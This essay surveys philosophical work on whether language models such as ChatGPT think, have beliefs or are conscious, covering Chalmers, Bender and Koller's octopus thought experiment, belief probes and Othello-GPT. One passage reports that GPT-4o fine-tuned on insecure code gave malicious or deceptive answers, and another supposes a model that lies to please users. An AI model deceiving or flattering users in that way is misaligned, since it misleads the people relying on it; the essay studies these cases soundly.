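In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers identifies what we talk to with a thread, a series of processing steps that passes on a conversation's history. He considers the model a poor candidate because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation can pass through servers in several places and each server handles many conversations.

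Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to these threads, meaning that one can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too. So having quasi-beliefs doesn't show that a thread thinks.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer a narrower unit, one model running in one conversation. If a service switches models halfway through, the new model has to build its own internal states from the transcript. A model that takes over after "His hunger" might be preparing to end the line with "habit" when the old one was preparing to end it with "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation has two minds in succession, while Chalmers would count one thread.

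Whether the thinker is the model or a conversation affects the argument about fixed weights, though Gottlieb and colleagues, who mostly talk about the model, hope it makes no difference. Fixed weights rule out change only in the model. If the thinker is a conversation, its states change with every message. But conversations may not be entirely separate thinkers. Smolin and Wilder could usually use a model's responses after one line of reasoning to predict some of its responses after another, though less well than when the responses shared the same reasoning.

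Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that LLMs play characters, and Beckmann and Butlin discuss whether these characters could be minds. Congdon objects to talk of quasi-beliefs because they invert instantly when a user asks the model to play a villain. But if the beliefs belong to the characters, nobody changes their mind when one character replaces another.

Some characters are also fairly stable. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin take this as evidence of a recurring "evil" character with its own mechanism inside the network.

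Dividing ChatGPT into separate conversations or characters could therefore explain away contradictions between them and allow for new beliefs during a chat, but it would not answer the use-mention charge. They all rely on the same training, so if the model's answer about Paris rests on beliefs about tokens, so do their answers.

The view that ChatGPT's characters do the thinking faces a further difficulty. Sherlock Holmes reasons superbly, but the only thinker involved was Arthur Conan Doyle. If ChatGPT's characters are fictional in the same way, their good inferences belong to nobody, and the only possible thinker is whatever works out what the character would say next. Its premises and its conclusion, that "France" comes next, would both be about text. That inference is correct, so the role-play view leads back to a thinker that is rational about tokens.

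## How does the paper compare with other work on the minds of language models?

Stoljar and Zhang contrast their argument with that of the linguists Bender and Koller, who asked in 2020 whether a system that learns only from text can connect words to the world. Philosophers have since asked whether language models have beliefs and whether they are conscious. None of these authors was replying to Stoljar and Zhang, but several of their arguments apply to the use-mention charge.

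### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that training on the form of language alone can't teach a system meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation, written as a set of pairs (e, i), between an expression e and the communicative intent i, which is what a speaker uses e to get across. To understand someone is to work out i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which is outside language. A text contains only the e's, so in their view no amount of text can teach a system the pairs.

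They illustrate this with a thought experiment:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation.
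4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so it sends that. A accepts the reply because she supplies the meaning herself.
5. A bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

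Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for help with a bear attack, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" ChatGPT now gives sensible advice about bears. This counts against their prediction that a system without a grasp of meaning will eventually reveal that in its answers. But ChatGPT differs from the octopus in their thought experiment, which learns only from text, because it has also learned from human ratings and, in recent versions, from images. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from text paired with something else, such as photos.

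Good answers alone might not persuade them. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Cappelen and Dever argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. On this view, if the octopus had told A how to tie the sticks into a spear, it would have answered her question. Bender and Koller could again say that A alone makes sense of the reply. This is convincing for "Cool idea, great job!", which would fit almost any message, but much less convincing for instructions that work.

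### Lack of meaning and lack of rationality

Bender and Koller's argument applies no matter how well a system reasons. In their view, an octopus that reasoned perfectly about patterns of letters would still understand nothing about coconuts. Stoljar and Zhang instead suppose that ChatGPT has beliefs, including the belief that Paris is in France, and argue that it would have reached them by bad inferences.

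The use-mention charge seems to rely on a similar assumption, that a system learning only from text must start from beliefs about text. But Stoljar and Zhang apply it only to premise beliefs, which creates a difficulty for them. If Bender and Koller are right, ChatGPT can't believe that Paris is in France, so it can't reach that belief by bad inference either. Any thoughts it had would be about tokens, and Stoljar and Zhang concede that those might be rational. ChatGPT would still not think about the world, but the reason would have nothing to do with the rationality premise. If Bender and Koller are wrong, and text can give ChatGPT a belief about Paris, it is hard to see why that belief couldn't be a premise for further conclusions, such as that Paris is in Europe.

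Stoljar and Zhang can reply that their opponents, not they, want to treat ChatGPT's answers as beliefs about Paris. But anyone who wants that will probably want to treat the beliefs behind the answers the same way.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) rejects the assumption that thinking requires senses. He imagines "pure thinkers", which can think but have never had any senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna described something close to one, a man created floating in the air who sees and touches nothing but still knows that he exists. Chalmers suggests that a computer with no inputs could likewise think about arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes.

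Such a thinker could also come to think about Barack Obama by reading about him, as people do who know him only from newspapers. Obama's life caused people to write sentences about him, and those sentences would cause the thinker's states, so a causal chain would connect him to the thought. The thinker still couldn't fully grasp some concepts, such as red. Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they actually think.

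He also suggests, in a point that bears more directly on the use-mention charge, that a thinker that knew only about the patterns in its text could form theories about the world that produces them. Physicists similarly form beliefs about electrons from instrument readings without confusing the two. The fact that "France" often follows "Paris is in" is weak evidence about a city. Millions of patterns from timetables, histories and travel guides are much better evidence, because they all fit together if there is a city in France called Paris. So even if all of ChatGPT's premise beliefs were about tokens, together they might confirm a conclusion about the world, and the inference would be correct by Stoljar and Zhang's own definition.

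Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained networks to predict sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks received only the sequences, but their activations came to encode how likely the process was to be in each of its hidden states. The experiment shows that learning to predict symbols can lead a network to track what produces them, though it used a small artificial world and leaves open whether ChatGPT does anything similar.

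### Do models represent the world?

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of what it takes to represent something. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, influence what the system does, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process that selected them for this role. They think there is good evidence that language models meet all five.

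Their main example is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that reads information from a network's activations. The probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. The model did equally well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

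A sceptic can point out that the moves fix the position on the board, so the model may only have a summary of its tokens. Cities are a harder case for the sceptic, because the word "Paris" doesn't contain a latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes could recover the locations of places from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned from text alone. The sceptic can reply that people tend to mention nearby cities together, so the model's state is about patterns of words that happen to match the map.

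Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether a toad's visual state represents flies or only the small, dark, moving things it snaps at, which are usually flies. The state carries information about both, so deciding between them requires a theory of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects for states that track the world, because tracking the world is a good way to predict words. On that view, the state that encodes where Paris is could be about Paris. Stoljar and Zhang's argument requires that no state ChatGPT reasons from is about things in the world, such as Paris.

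Goldstein and Levinstein look for stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world, because representation alone isn't enough for belief. A road map represents Paris but has no beliefs. Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, break a task into parts, write a plan, test the result and try again when it fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs and desires. But the user supplies the goal, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

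They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is again that each conversation is a separate agent. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, in which case some of them are lies. They find the evidence inconclusive. ChatGPT might therefore represent the world and still have no beliefs to infer anything from, which would support Stoljar and Zhang's conclusion, though not for the reason they give.

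### What would count as a belief inside a model?

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations, because researchers can inspect and edit a network far more easily than a brain. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four conditions for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy. The state should mostly be right about things the model ought to know, such as that Paris is in France.
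- Coherence. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the mark. It should also work for combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity. The same way of marking truth should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use. The model should rely on the mark when it decides what to write. Suppose a user asks what to take out in the rain, and the model recommends an umbrella. If researchers flip its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and it recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the mark.

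Coherence differs from Stoljar and Zhang's demand for rationality, though the two sound alike. Coherence concerns how beliefs fit together at one time, while their demand concerns how a thinker gets from one belief to another. A system could have many consistent beliefs without ever inferring anything, and it could also make good inferences from beliefs that contradict each other, like a detective who reasons carefully from two incompatible witness statements.

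Herrmann and Levinstein considered a condition closer to Stoljar and Zhang's, that a model should draw reasonable inferences from its evidence. They call this tenable but prefer accuracy, because it is much easier to check whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable. They also treat all four of their conditions as matters of degree, with no fixed score below which a model stops being a thinker. If a model does badly on them, it isn't very useful to describe it as having beliefs.

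Existing methods for reading beliefs from activations don't work well by these standards. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes had high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences contained no negations, so they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't prevent this. A method by Burns and colleagues, which searches for states that behave consistently instead of ones that match known facts, also failed on negations.

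These results show that the probes had found something other than truth, but they don't show that the models had no beliefs. The probes might have detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence, or whether it is easy to verify online. This is hard to rule out because researchers can only test sentences whose truth they already agree on, and those are usually sentences that people often write. Stoljar and Zhang's case would be stronger if models tracked only what people tend to write. A state that tracked truth even where most writers are wrong would be good evidence against them.

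### Consciousness is a different question

Chalmers uses "conscious" to mean having subjective experience, such as the experience of seeing red or feeling sad. Thinking may not require this. Someone can go to bed stuck on a crossword clue and wake up with the answer, and if their mind was working on the clue overnight, it was thinking without experience. Conversely, a fish may feel pain without reasoning about anything. So ChatGPT could think without being conscious, or be conscious without thinking in Stoljar and Zhang's sense. Some philosophers, however, hold that mental states represent things only because of experience. On their view, a system that was never conscious couldn't think about Paris.

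Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, looks for a feature of language models that makes consciousness probable, and considers four candidates. The first is what models say about themselves, which had persuaded the Google engineer Blake Lemoine that LaMDA 2 was sentient. But when Reed Berkowitz put one of Lemoine's questions to GPT-3 with the word "not" added, it sometimes answered that it was not sentient. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about consciousness, so they can imitate that writing.

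The second feature is that models seem conscious to some users, but people in the 1960s had the same reaction to ELIZA, a very simple chat program. The third is skill in conversation, which Chalmers thinks matters mainly as a sign of the fourth, general intelligence. One model can write code and poetry, play games and give advice, and many researchers regard this flexible use of information as a central sign of consciousness. Chalmers thinks this gives some limited reason to take seriously the idea that language models are conscious.

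Chalmers considers the objection that language models can't be conscious because only living tissue, or electrochemical processing like the brain's, can be. He rejects this because he thinks consciousness depends on how the parts connect rather than on what they are made of. He also considers the objection that language models lack senses and a body. He replies that a system without them would have no sensory experience but might still experience reasoning, and that some models already process images or control robots. He found no strong evidence that the models of the time were conscious.

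In his 2025 paper on interpreting AI systems, Chalmers sets aside whether the systems have minds and looks for "generalized propositional attitudes". Like his quasi-beliefs, these attitudes require too little to challenge Stoljar and Zhang's argument, since even a thermostat plausibly has them.

Because these authors ask different questions, different discoveries would change their minds:

| Work | Question | Main evidence | What would count against the verdict |
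|---|---|---|---|
| Stoljar and Zhang | Does ChatGPT think? | What its premise beliefs would be about | Good inferences about the world |
| Bender and Koller | Can text alone teach meaning? | What the training data leave out | A way to learn intents from text alone |
| Chalmers | Are models conscious? | Self-reports, general abilities | Convincing descriptions of experience from a model that never trained on any |
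| Goldstein and Levinstein | Do models have beliefs and desires? | Internal states and behaviour | Proof that goals are, or aren't, stable across prompts |

### Can one dismiss model minds outright?

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments that language models have no minds. One is based on models' failures on slightly altered tasks. Like Cappelen and Dever, they reply that such failures can have causes other than the lack of a mind. For example, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as individual letters. The mistake may then come from the form of the input rather than from poor reasoning.

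The other way appeals to how models work or how engineers trained them, as when someone says that ChatGPT only predicts the next token. For this to rule out a mental explanation, the two explanations must compete, and the one about tokens must be better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. Brain cells and beliefs both explain what people do, without competing. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" involves predicting a token, but it is also a logic problem. "It predicts tokens" is true whatever a model writes, so it doesn't indicate which problems the model can solve.

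Some critics argue instead that models don't have minds because they lack the necessary history or body. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such arguments depend on disputed theories about what minds require.

The use-mention charge resembles the argument from how models work, since it goes from facts about ChatGPT's processing to a claim about what its beliefs would be about. ChatGPT processes tokens at every step, but it doesn't follow that all its beliefs would be about tokens. Human beliefs depend on neurons, but hardly any are about neurons. Stoljar and Zhang would need a separate reason to think that ChatGPT's premise beliefs are about the text it processes.

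As a cautious alternative, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it can be legitimate to say that a model believes or wants something, because on some plausible theories a belief is just an internal state with the right content and the right effects. They are much more reluctant to call a model conscious. One of the usual effects of a belief is that it leads to other beliefs that it supports, so even on this undemanding view, someone who says that ChatGPT believes Paris is in France has to show that the state behind its answer can lead to other beliefs in this way.
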